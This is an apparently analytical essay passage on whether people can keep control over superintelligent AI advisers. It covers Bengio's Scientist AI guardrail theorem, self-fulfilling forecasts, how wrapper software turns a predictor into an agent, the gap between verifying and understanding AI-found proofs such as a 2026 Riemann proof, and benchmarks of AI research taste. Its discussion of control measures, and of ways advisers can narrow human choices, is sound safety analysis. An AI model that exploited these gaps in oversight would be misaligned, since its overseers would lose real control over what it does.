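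Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would push the risk of that harm past a chosen threshold despite the guardrail. They group possible predictors by score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and training can multiply that share by at most C. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most C × R. For example, if R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance is at most one in a million.

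The proof is only a few lines long, so the strength of the argument depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because the harms they consider would require many wrong answers that fit together. Their example is a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail would have to make 10,000 errors, all in the dangerous direction. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all of them occurring would be 10 to the power of −20,000. But the theorem does not assume independence, and errors with a common cause could be far more likely to occur together.

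Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, an essay in favour of tool-like AI, calls for autonomous systems to come with a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The theorem gives reasons but no number, because nobody can compute C or R directly. Experiments could show that R is too large, but they couldn't show by themselves that it is small. The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes from too little data, or agents that people build on top of the predictor.

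Someone also has to specify the harm that the guardrail screens for and set its thresholds. If a promising carbon-capture material resembles a poison, a strict guardrail might withhold predictions about it, and the government may never learn how well it would have worked. Whoever sets the thresholds therefore has some agenda control, even if the predictor has no aims.

Scientist AI was still in development in late 2026. LawZero (2026) announced in July that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing the system's main components. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (Korea Times, 2026) reported that LawZero's funding from the Canadian and German governments was 300 million Canadian dollars. *How to keep AI in check?* (Be Giant, 2026) says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and that they will first be used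 to block harmful actions by other AI systems. This use will test the guardrail, but it won't show how well people can direct research with the predictor.

### Three answers to one request

Suppose a government asks a superintelligent AI for a material that captures carbon dioxide from the air. The AI could provide a single recommendation, ten ranked options with their trade-offs, or a predictive model that the government's own staff can query.

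| Form of answer | What people can still decide | What the AI has settled |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Whether to accept it, refuse it or ask again | The balance between cost, water use and other properties |
| Ten ranked options | Which trade-off to accept | Which ten materials to show and which properties to report |
| A model to query | Which materials to consider and what to ask about them | The predictions |

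The AI's only recommendation is a zinc-based powder that captures carbon dioxide for $90 a tonne, compared with $200 a tonne for the older material the government would otherwise use. If the government plans to capture 10 million tonnes a year, refusing the powder would cost it an extra $1.1 billion a year. Officials will therefore accept any drawback they consider less serious than that expense, unless they can ask again and get something better.

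The ranked list lets officials change their minds without making another request. Suppose the powder is the cheapest option at $90 a tonne and uses 6 cubic metres of water per tonne, while the fourth option costs $120 and uses 1. The fourth becomes the better choice if officials value water at more than $6 a cubic metre. After a drought they might value it at $10, which would bring the full cost to $150 for the powder and $130 for the fourth option. Officials can make this choice because the options differ in water use and the AI reported the difference. If all ten materials had needed the same rare metal, the list would not have helped officials avoid it. Officials could also have two AIs argue for and against an option before a human judge.

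The model gives officials the most freedom and the most work. They can ask about materials that wouldn't have made the AI's list, or about how the powder would perform on a humid coast, but they have to come up with the candidates themselves. If one compound in a million meets their needs and their chemists enter 1,000 a day, the search will take nearly three years on average. A program that tried a million compounds an hour would take about an hour, so they would probably write one. The program would then propose the candidates, but the officials would have chosen what it searches for.

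A well-calibrated model would also help when people choose designs by an imperfect score, because its predictions already allow for the error that makes a top-scoring design look better than it is. The model still answers only the questions people ask, so if nobody asks whether the powder harms fish, the officials may not find out until fish have been harmed.

### Answers that change what happens next

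An adviser can affect the outcome even if it only makes predictions. Suppose investors will build a factory for the new material if an AI gives it at least a 50% chance of commercial success. The material has a 90% chance if the factory is built and a 5% chance if it isn't. The AI could announce either figure and be correct. Bengio and colleagues recognise that in such cases an AI that only makes predictions could, in effect, choose which prediction comes true.

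One of their replies is to ask what would happen if the answer had no effect on the world, as the counterfactual oracle does. Here the answer would be 5%, because without a favourable forecast nobody builds the factory. But if investors read this as an ordinary forecast, they won't build it, so the answer affects the outcome after all. It would be better to ask for the chance of success with the factory and without it. Both figures stay the same whatever the AI announces, and the investors still decide whether to build.

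In the 2026 design, a separate program chooses between self-fulfilling predictions, using explicit criteria that people can audit. Sometimes no prediction would be correct once announced. Suppose the government will act to prevent a shortage if the AI puts its probability at 50% or more, and that acting would cut the probability from 80% to 10%. A prediction of 50% would be 40 points too high, while one just below 50% would be about 30 points too low. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the program could choose the prediction with roughly the smallest error. Here it would choose the lower figure, and the government would do nothing about a shortage that was 80% likely. Criteria that also counted harm could avoid this, but people would have to decide how much weight to give harm.

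Bengio and colleagues note that many answers could each pass the guardrail and still have a large combined effect. If a thousand answers each raised the odds of some harm by 1%, and their effects multiplied, the odds would rise about 21,000-fold.

Earlier choices can narrow later ones in a similar way. Once a government has built its capture plants around a zinc powder, it will probably ask for better zinc powders. Drexler's engineering service might strengthen this tendency, because its design generators can draw on a catalogue of past designs. Officials could sometimes request a design from scratch, but the cost of replacing the plants would still be a reason not to adopt it.

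### Turning an adviser into an agent

People can also turn an adviser into an agent with fairly simple software. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that keeps asking the Scientist AI how an agent with a certain goal would act, and then carries out each answer. The whole system would be pursuing a goal even if the Scientist AI itself still had none.

The officials' search program already does part of this. It queries the AI about one compound after another and keeps the best. If the officials connected it to a laboratory, it could also make the compounds, and if they gave it a bank account, it could order the ingredients. Each addition would save time, and people might build an agent step by step without ever deciding to.

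Bengio and colleagues would use a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail that checks questions and answers for danger. They also say that technical measures won't be enough without laws and treaties. Keep The Future Human warns that people can usually remove technical safeguards once a model is openly available. A company that runs the model on its own computers can keep the guardrail in place, but it then has more power over everyone who depends on the model.

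### Whether advisers can compete with agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that AI systems that act will outperform those that only advise. One reason is that waiting for people takes time and costs money. The other is that an AI may learn more if it can choose its own data, experiments and calculations. If so, an AI that could only advise would be less intelligent as well as slower.

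Suppose a project needs 100 experiments in sequence and each takes an hour. Robots directed by an AI could finish in just over four days. If a person took a day to approve and run each experiment, the project would take more than three months.

Bengio and colleagues reply that research doesn't require an agent, because a predictor can identify which experiments would be most informative. This partly answers the point about learning, since the predictor's suggestions can be as well chosen as an agent's. But people still have to run the experiments, so the delay remains.

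Developments in 2025 and 2026 support Branwen's prediction about what people would build. Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2025 that the leading AI companies were concentrating on general-purpose agents. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that goes from a research idea to a finished paper on its own. One of its papers passed peer review at a 2025 workshop, and *Nature* published the research behind the system in March 2026. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes AI systems that propose experiments, run them in automated laboratories, process the results and start again. ARIA, a research funding agency, considers these early signs of a possible large acceleration in discovery.

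LawZero is also moving toward agents. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that current research includes agentic extensions of the Scientist AI. LawZero would keep any agency in separate code that people can audit, and use the predictor as a check. But if even the main developer of a non-agentic AI expects people to want agents, a market for AI systems that only advise seems unlikely to last without rules to protect it.

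This evidence is weaker support for the claim that acting makes an AI better at research, because none of these examples compares an agent with an equally intelligent adviser on the same task. Companies may prefer agents because agents save labour, even if their discoveries are no better. That preference would still be enough to support Branwen's economic argument.

Keep The Future Human argues that scientists with powerful tools could achieve nearly everything people want from AI, though it accepts that progress would be slower and cures for diseases would take longer. It opposes building superintelligence until people can guarantee that it is safe and beneficial, and its view that tools are "probably manageable" applies to systems about as powerful as today's best. It therefore offers little guidance on how people could control a superintelligent tool.

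Branwen's argument is strongest for work with rapid feedback, such as designing and testing materials. But a government may choose a carbon-capture material only once every several years, and the plants take years to build. An extra month of human deliberation would slow it down relatively little, even if agents had done all the research.

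## Whether people can check and understand what they are given

Extra time to deliberate helps a government only if its officials can judge the proposal. With the help of experts, they may be able to verify that a carbon-capture powder absorbs as much gas as the AI predicted. They would need separate abilities to understand why it does so and to foresee what will happen when hundreds of plants use the powder for thirty years.

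People often have one of these abilities without the others. Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it works, and Heidari and Mohseni note that they still use lithium this way. With CFCs, the gases that cooled refrigerators from the 1930s, people lacked foresight. Chemists knew exactly what the molecules were, and tests showed that they were not flammable or poisonous, but nobody worked out until 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer.

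Verification, understanding and foresight give people different kinds of control. If officials can only verify the powder, they can reject it when it fails its test. If their chemists also understand how it works, the officials can ask for a version without zinc or have the powder repaired when it stops working. But they need foresight to decide whether they want the powder at all.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

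The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Finding the smaller one, 89, by trying the primes in order takes 24 divisions, while checking the answer 89 × 97 takes one multiplication. With primes of 300 digits, a laptop can still do the multiplication instantly, but finding the primes is so hard that much of internet security depends on that difficulty.

Finding a proof may also require searching through an enormous number of possible arguments, while checking it requires reading only one. Computer scientists have not proved that such a gap must exist in general. Whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly is still an open question, known as the P versus NP problem.

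The main reason to hope that people could supervise an AI much more capable than themselves is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. But this depends on the claim being checked. An experiment can show that a powder captures 90% of the carbon dioxide passing through it, but no experiment can show that a cheaper powder does not exist, because that is a claim about every possible alternative. Officials can therefore check the AI's design much more easily than its decision to offer them that design instead of another.

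### When checking is slow

Detecting rare harms requires large trials. Suppose a drug kills one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no such death, and a trial would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one. If 50 million people then take the drug, it will kill about 5,000 of them.

Delayed harms take time to detect, and extra laboratories don't help much. Engineers can sometimes make a material age faster by heating it, but they have to know something about how it ages to tell whether heating it is a fair substitute for waiting years. So people may need to understand a technology in order to verify it.

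Other flaws appear only at scale. A controller that charges a home battery whenever electricity is cheap may work perfectly in a trial of ten homes. If a million homes install it and each battery draws 5 kilowatts, a drop in price will make demand jump by 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors.

Effects on society are even harder to check. A country cannot both adopt and decline a technology to compare the results, and its citizens may disagree about which result is better. A superintelligence might predict these effects well, but people would then have to check the prediction, which could take as long as waiting for the effects.

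### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics avoids most of these problems, since a proof stays valid however old it is and however many people use it. Computers can also check a proof if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Mathematics should therefore be where people have the best chance of keeping up with superhuman AI.

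On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The other 400 or so needed a human reader or another kind of check.

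OpenAI released 722 manuscripts and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The low number of withdrawals is little evidence of how many errors remained, since nobody could have read all the manuscripts in a day. Even the proofs that were checked had not necessarily been read. In *After the heroes* (2026), McBurnett describes downloading all the Lean proofs and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any of them.

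The most famous result came six weeks later. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, points out that there was no paper, only a four-page note and an archive of Lean code. The archive had 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more Lean than humans have ever written.

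Other people had checked it within a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had to establish:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement. Two independent tools compared them.
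4. The proof is valid. Several checkers accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Checking a proof can be much faster than finding it. Alpöge and Claude developed the Lean proof over nearly six weeks. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independently written checker accepted all of it in under 28 minutes.

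Only the first item on the list depended mainly on human judgement, and people could judge it well because the statement is short and mathematicians have studied it for generations. A ministry that wants a safe battery has no comparable statement of what it wants. Its engineers could prove that a design meets a formal definition of safety, but they would have to write the definition first, and they might leave out the swelling in hot weather.

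### From 17 million lines to an explanation

Reading the original archive at one line a minute, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would take a person about 140 years. Some of the archive's length was unnecessary. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge first said the written version was over 250,000 pages long, then admitted that this figure was a joke and the actual length was about 60,000 pages.

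On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a rewritten proof of the same theorems. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives the new proof's length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. At a line a minute, reading full-time, the compact edition would take about eight months and the readable one two and a half years. The reader would still have to know a great deal of number theory, but within five days the proof had become short enough for a person to read in a career.

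The blog Computational Complexity (2026) describes the de Bruijn factor, which is the length of a formal proof divided by the length of the ordinary one. If a page holds 40 lines, the original archive was about seven times as long as its 60,000-page written version. At the same ratio, written versions of the shorter editions would be roughly 270 and 1,100 pages long. These estimates are rough, because compact code may leave more for a written version to explain.

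Mathematicians began work on an explanation at once. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide within two days, using Claude and two other AI tools, but it was still a draft and rested on thirteen unproved hypotheses. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into fourteen components and places the difficulty in one estimate. Two better-understood steps then turn that estimate into the final result. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on the proof.

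AI can help people understand its proofs by explaining them. But an AI that explains its own proposal could mislead people, as in the models of biased advisers. In mathematics, readers have some protection because they can check each claim in the explanation against the formal proof. An official reading an AI's account of why a new material will be good for the economy has no such proof to check it against.

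Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The conjecture concerns yes-or-no questions on random inputs and implies that, for most inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer them with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026) reports that a research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence found the proof on the third day of a run.

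| | Who chose the problem | Who or what checked the proof | Who understood it by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, which gave the model about 4,000 problems | Lean for about 45% | Unclear for most of them |
| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann posed it, and Alpöge took it up | Several independent checkers, run by many people | Nobody in full |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | Aaronson and Ambainis posed it | Lean and human experts | The experts who worked through it |

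People chose the problems in all three cases, but this gave them less control than it may seem, because an AI can answer a different question from the one people asked. In August 2026, Anthropic described a case in which someone had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but produced a new result about the Riemann zeta function. Alpöge and another mathematician then examined the work to understand it, while a colleague and Claude wrote a version of it in Lean.

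Alpöge not only chose the problem for the November proof but also steered Claude towards combining two ideas that worked in a simpler setting. Near the end, though, he said Claude "far outpaced" him.

### How mathematicians responded

After OpenAI's September result on fluid flow, Aaronson wrote that he did not expect to be needed to prove a theorem again. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes this and describes a talk that Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI startup, gave at Berkeley two days after the result. Ono told about 150 students and researchers that the profession they were training for might not exist. The audience was angry and interrupted nearly every slide.

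Others thought the work would change rather than end. Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", meaning explaining, reviewing and improving proofs. McBurnett quotes him as wanting each result to get "its right proof rather than its first proof". The number theorist Kevin Buzzard said of the Riemann proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

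De Toffoli and Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must give people insight and be something they can share and follow, and that the AI results therefore do not qualify. They accept that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, so by their standard a flawed argument that people can follow may be closer to a real proof than a flawless one they can't.

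Part of this dispute is about the word "proof". Number theorists had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisations. Those that needed only the versions Alpöge proved now hold without that assumption, even if nobody can explain his proof. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that mathematicians usually want more from a proof than to know that its conclusion is true. They also want methods they can use on other problems, and confirming a proof with a checker does not supply any.

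Mathematicians had a milder version of this argument in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem by having a computer check more cases than a person could. Heidari and Mohseni think mathematicians came to accept the result partly because humans had designed the proof's strategy and could understand the program. A proof found by AI may not follow any strategy that humans knew in advance.

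### Devices that worked before anyone could explain them

Engineers have met the same problem with physical objects. In December 2024 Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University and its collaborators published designs for wireless chip components that they had created with deep learning. A neural network predicted how a pattern of metal would handle radio waves, and a search program used those predictions to test huge numbers of patterns. The best patterns looked almost random. The group had some of the components manufactured and found that they performed well, but Sengupta said that humans could not really understand the designs.

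This is a favourable case for verification because engineers can measure a chip's signal in an afternoon and know the laws that govern it. However, they could not explain why one odd shape worked better than another, so they could still choose a chip by its measurements but would struggle to modify it by hand.

An older experiment shows what can go wrong. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), Adrian Thompson used a program that imitates evolution to configure 100 cells of a real chip so that they could tell a high tone from a low one. After thousands of generations, the circuit worked almost perfectly. Some of its cells had no wired path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when Thompson disabled them. It also got worse when he moved it to a different part of the same chip, because it relied on physical quirks of the original spot.

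The tests had been accurate, but they covered only one chip in one room. An engineer who understood the design might have foreseen the problem. Thompson later tested candidates on several chips and at different temperatures, which produced sturdier circuits. Broader testing can therefore replace some understanding, provided someone thinks of the conditions that matter.

### Could people follow a superhuman science?

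Ted Chiang imagined people in this position in *Catching crumbs from the table*, a short story that *Nature* published in 2000. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people whose parents had them genetically altered before birth, now do all the science. They share it through a direct link between brains and computers that ordinary humans cannot use.

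The human scientists who stayed in the field work as interpreters. Some decipher translations of metahuman papers, and others take apart metahuman devices to find out what principles they use. A third group studies a metahuman particle collider from a distance, using a metahuman detector they don't understand. These scientists benefit from the new science and face no threat from the people who make it, but they have no say in its direction.

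The editorial gives one practical reason to continue. Human researchers might notice uses that metahumans overlook because they don't need them, such as a therapy that would let adults raise their own intelligence gradually. People who can interpret a science may therefore be able to steer its use as well as understand it, since they may find something in it that they want and its makers never intended to offer.

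Robin Hanson had been more optimistic two years earlier, in the discussion of Vinge's essay. Vinge thought superhuman minds would be as far beyond people as people are beyond goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas humans have general language and can learn new concepts. He accepted that one person can handle only so much complexity, but denied that this limits humanity as a whole, since groups already manage systems that no member fully understands.

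Damien Sullivan made a similar argument from computer science. A universal computer can carry out any computation that another computer can, given enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper seems to be a universal computer. So Sullivan expected that a broad-minded person could grasp any idea a superhuman mind had, "given time and data". But Sullivan allowed that some ideas might have too many parts for a human memory to hold, and that much faster minds might overwhelm us.

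Sullivan's argument proves less than it seems to, because being able to carry out any computation guarantees that people can verify a formal argument in principle, but not that they will understand it. A person who follows every instruction in a program will get the right output but may not know what the program is for. Heidari and Mohseni make the same point about a mathematician who checks a proof line by line and learns that the theorem is true without learning why.

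Hanson's claim has better support from experience. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), looked for chess ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. They kept ideas that were uncommon in human games and that they could teach to a weaker version of the program. Four leading grandmasters tried positions that used these ideas, saw AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

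Four players is a small sample, and some of the improvement could have come from practice. A more important limitation is that the researchers had discarded ideas that even a weaker program could not learn, so the result shows that some superhuman knowledge can be taught, but not how much. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the Riemann proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that commentators first suspected was a mistake. Go players later studied AlphaGo's games and changed how they played.

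The Riemann proof also gives Hanson some support. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that it seems to contain all the number theory of the last fifty years, so much of it uses concepts that people already have. Specialists can divide it among themselves, much as Hanson expected. The proof also shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, which suggests that the first version was much harder to read than it had to be.

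But this test relies on existing concepts, so it may be easier than understanding what a superintelligence produces. Suppose an AI working alone builds twenty new theories, each dependent on the one before, and a good student needs six months to learn each. It would take ten years for anyone to understand the last one. Dividing the work among more people wouldn't help, because a student can't start on the twentieth theory without some grasp of the nineteenth.

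In Chiang's story, experiments confirm one scholar's reading of metahuman genetics papers that are by then ten years old. The story is therefore compatible with Hanson's claim that people can eventually understand such work. Its human scientists have lost control because they understand too late, after the metahumans have moved on. Mathematics in 2026 is fairly similar. Experts can follow a particular proof if they spend enough time on it, but AI can produce hundreds more in the meantime.

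Suppose AI produces 1,000 important results in one year and doubles its output every year, while people can come to understand 500 a year. After five years there will be 31,000 results, and people will understand 2,500 of them, or about 8%. Although people will understand more science each year, they will understand a smaller share of the science they use.

### Recording what people understand

Heidari and Mohseni propose that scientists keep track of the gap between findings that are verified and findings that are also understood. They call a finding "verified" if someone has checked it by a method the scientific community accepts, such as replication or formal proof. A verified finding is "understood" if members of the community can also explain, defend and contest it, and the community keeps the skills to do so without depending on a particular AI system.

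They suggest four rules for findings that are verified but not understood:

- A paper that reports a finding by AI should state whether any human can explain why it holds.
- An argument that relies on a finding nobody understands should say so.
- Funders and universities should treat the work of understanding such findings as research, and pay and reward people for it.
- Researchers should start with findings whose failure would be costly or hard to reverse, or on which many others depend. Findings that affect what people decide to pursue also get priority.

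Society could still use a finding before anyone understood it. A treatment that works in clinical trials could go to patients with the label "verified" while researchers tried to explain it. Heidari and Mohseni would also let researchers skip the work of understanding a finding in an emergency, but only if the stakes are exceptional and people have agreed to it democratically, among other conditions.

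The labels fit Heidari and Mohseni's preference for rules that others can check, because when someone says a result is understood, colleagues can ask them to explain it.

Under this scheme, the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem would count as understood and the Riemann hypothesis, for now, as verified. An OpenAI manuscript with no formal proof and no competent reader would be neither. The scheme would become harder to apply as people came to understand a proof like the Riemann one, because mathematicians can grasp a proof's overall strategy long before they can defend every part. Heidari and Mohseni accept that understanding comes in degrees, so a field may need more than two labels.

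How well the rules work also depends on who follows them. Heidari and Mohseni address scientists and the institutions that fund and train them, and recognise that AI companies are not bound in the same way. A company that releases results faster than anyone can examine them widens the gap, and the scientists who have to close it may need that company's AI to do so.

For technology, the largest omission is foresight. A sodium battery could be verified, because it survived ten thousand charges in a laboratory, and understood, because chemists can explain the oxide, even though nobody has considered what happens when a million batteries charge at once. The priority rule helps because it directs attention to failures that would be hard to reverse. If the label also listed the test conditions, such as the temperatures, the number of years and the number of units, a ministry could better see what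 it still had to find out before approving the battery.

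## Whether people do the selecting in practice

A label that lists a battery's test conditions helps only if the person approving the battery reads it and can act on it. Some evidence on how people behave in that position comes from laboratories that use AI to do science and from experiments in which people decide whether to follow a machine's recommendation.

### Four AI research systems

In May 2026 *Nature* published studies of two AI systems that suggest what scientists should test. One of them, Co-Scientist, is a group of agents built on Google's Gemini model that generate, criticise and compare hypotheses, with a supervising agent coordinating the work. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes how researchers used it to look for drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The system proposed candidates, and the researchers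 chose some to test on four lines of leukaemia cells. One compound, KIRA6, was most active against one line and less active against two others.

The other system, Robin, covers more of the research cycle. Researchers used it to study dry macular degeneration, a disease that can damage central vision. Robin proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris, and the researchers ran the first experiments. Robin then recommended measuring gene activity in cells treated with a particular compound. The results pointed to a gene involved in moving fats out of cells, and Robin then identified two more drugs to try. People chose the disease and did the laboratory work, but the AI suggested the treatment strategy, the follow-up experiment and the next drugs.

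Zheng and colleagues developed the 9A Framework to compare such systems. It records who does each activity in a research project and who has authority over the decisions that follow. One party may have the right to propose a hypothesis, another to approve the experiment and a third to stop it. An AI critic, for example, may find a flaw but lack the power to halt the work.

The framework has been applied to Co-Scientist, the Virtual Lab and AutoResearchClaw. In the Virtual Lab, an AI "principal investigator" leads discussions among AI scientists. AutoResearchClaw carries out a research project in stages and can stop at checkpoints for a person's decision. The table also includes Robin, based on Thakur's description.

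| System | What the AI does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Generates, criticises and ranks hypotheses | The objective, and which hypotheses to test in the laboratory |
| Virtual Lab | Discusses and analyses the problem, with one agent directing the others | The objective, and any change of direction |
| AutoResearchClaw | Carries out the research | Whether to continue at the checkpoints |
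| Robin | Proposes hypotheses and experiments, interprets data and suggests what to do next | The disease, and whether to run the experiments |

A scientist using Co-Scientist can choose among rival hypotheses, while a person at an AutoResearchClaw checkpoint has something closer to a veto. But the AI produces the options in both cases, so it has a good deal of control over what people can choose.

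People clearly do steer what Co-Scientist works on. When researchers in a separate 2025 study asked it for drugs against liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, it suggested different candidates. Two of the three recommended drugs that act on gene regulation significantly reduced scarring in laboratory-grown tissue.

It is harder to tell how much people direct the research after setting its aim. Zheng and colleagues worked from published descriptions of the systems, which show who was allowed to decide, but not how often scientists rejected the hypothesis the AI ranked highest, or whether they had good reasons when they accepted it.

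### Can AI judge what is worth trying?

Many researchers expect people to keep deciding what is worth trying, an ability they often call taste. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that its coding agents produced. This measure could understate the agents' influence on plans, because one sentence can end a research programme that took thousands of lines of code.

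Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested part of this ability directly in *TasteVal*. They define research taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, but their benchmark covers only the last two. It has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. A "Researcher", either a person or the AI under test, decides which experiments to run. The same separate AI always writes the code and reports the results, so a model can't do well just because it is a better programmer.

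Each Researcher could use one high-end chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts were paid to study the relevant literature first but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt on each task was the baseline.

The main measure is the computing time a Researcher needs to reach a given score. If the best expert takes 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model is twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts'. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their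 final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

AI can already beat experts at choosing experiments when someone has given it a clear problem and a score to improve. The strongest experts still had one advantage over Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. They began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

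Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas by having an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature. This is limited evidence for a human advantage, because none of the experts' submissions did either. About 72% of them combined known methods, and most of the rest followed a standard recipe.

In four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four tasks, this drop could be due to chance, and the experts never tried the tasks with the rule hidden. But these tasks are the part of the study closest to ordinary research, where scientists often have to decide what to measure.

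None of this tests the choice of aims. Someone had already decided to pursue a better language model of a certain kind and had written the score that defined "better". Jaffe and Sherburn say they left out the choice of problems, which they consider an important part of taste.

### Judging proposals before anyone tries them

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a different benchmark with a similar name, comes closer to testing the choice of problems. An AI wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them. Models then had to predict which of two proposals the researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Another researcher would match it an estimated 77% of the time.

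The comparison favours people to some extent, because their preferences define the right answer. A model that correctly predicted which proposal would turn out better would be marked wrong whenever the researchers preferred the other one. The researchers also found the task hard. They agreed only 53% of the time at first, and 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. The 77% figure comes from further narrowing the set to pairs with clearly different scores.

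In this real case, AI made the proposals and people selected among them. It suggests that a single expert's choice among research proposals is quite noisy. A laboratory could make more consistent choices by having two people discuss each decision, although they could agree and both be wrong.

Other researchers want to measure taste by results. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses records of past work by AI agents to find points where the work could have gone in two directions. A model picks one before seeing any outcome, and the direction that later led to the better result counts as the better choice. This method doesn't rely on experts' opinions, but it needs a measure of how good a result is.

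Developers may also be able to train models to judge which research matters. Zheng and colleagues cite work on whether a model can learn what is scientifically significant from the research community's feedback, such as citations. They also cite a study in which AI agreed with experts more about established breakthroughs than about which open questions to pursue. Training on citations could narrow that gap. However, a model trained this way would learn which aims scientists have rewarded, and people might want research to serve others. If few scientists work on a disease, papers about it will get few citations even if many people have it.

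### How much research AI finishes alone

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's November estimates of how often its agents complete the research tasks that staff give them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46% without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

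The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from staff learning which tasks to hand over. A success rate for delegated tasks also leaves out decisions about what to delegate. An agent could complete all of its tasks whether people chose them or just passed on another AI's suggestions.

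In interviews, OpenAI's staff criticised the agents' research judgement and said that humans had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. But they also said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

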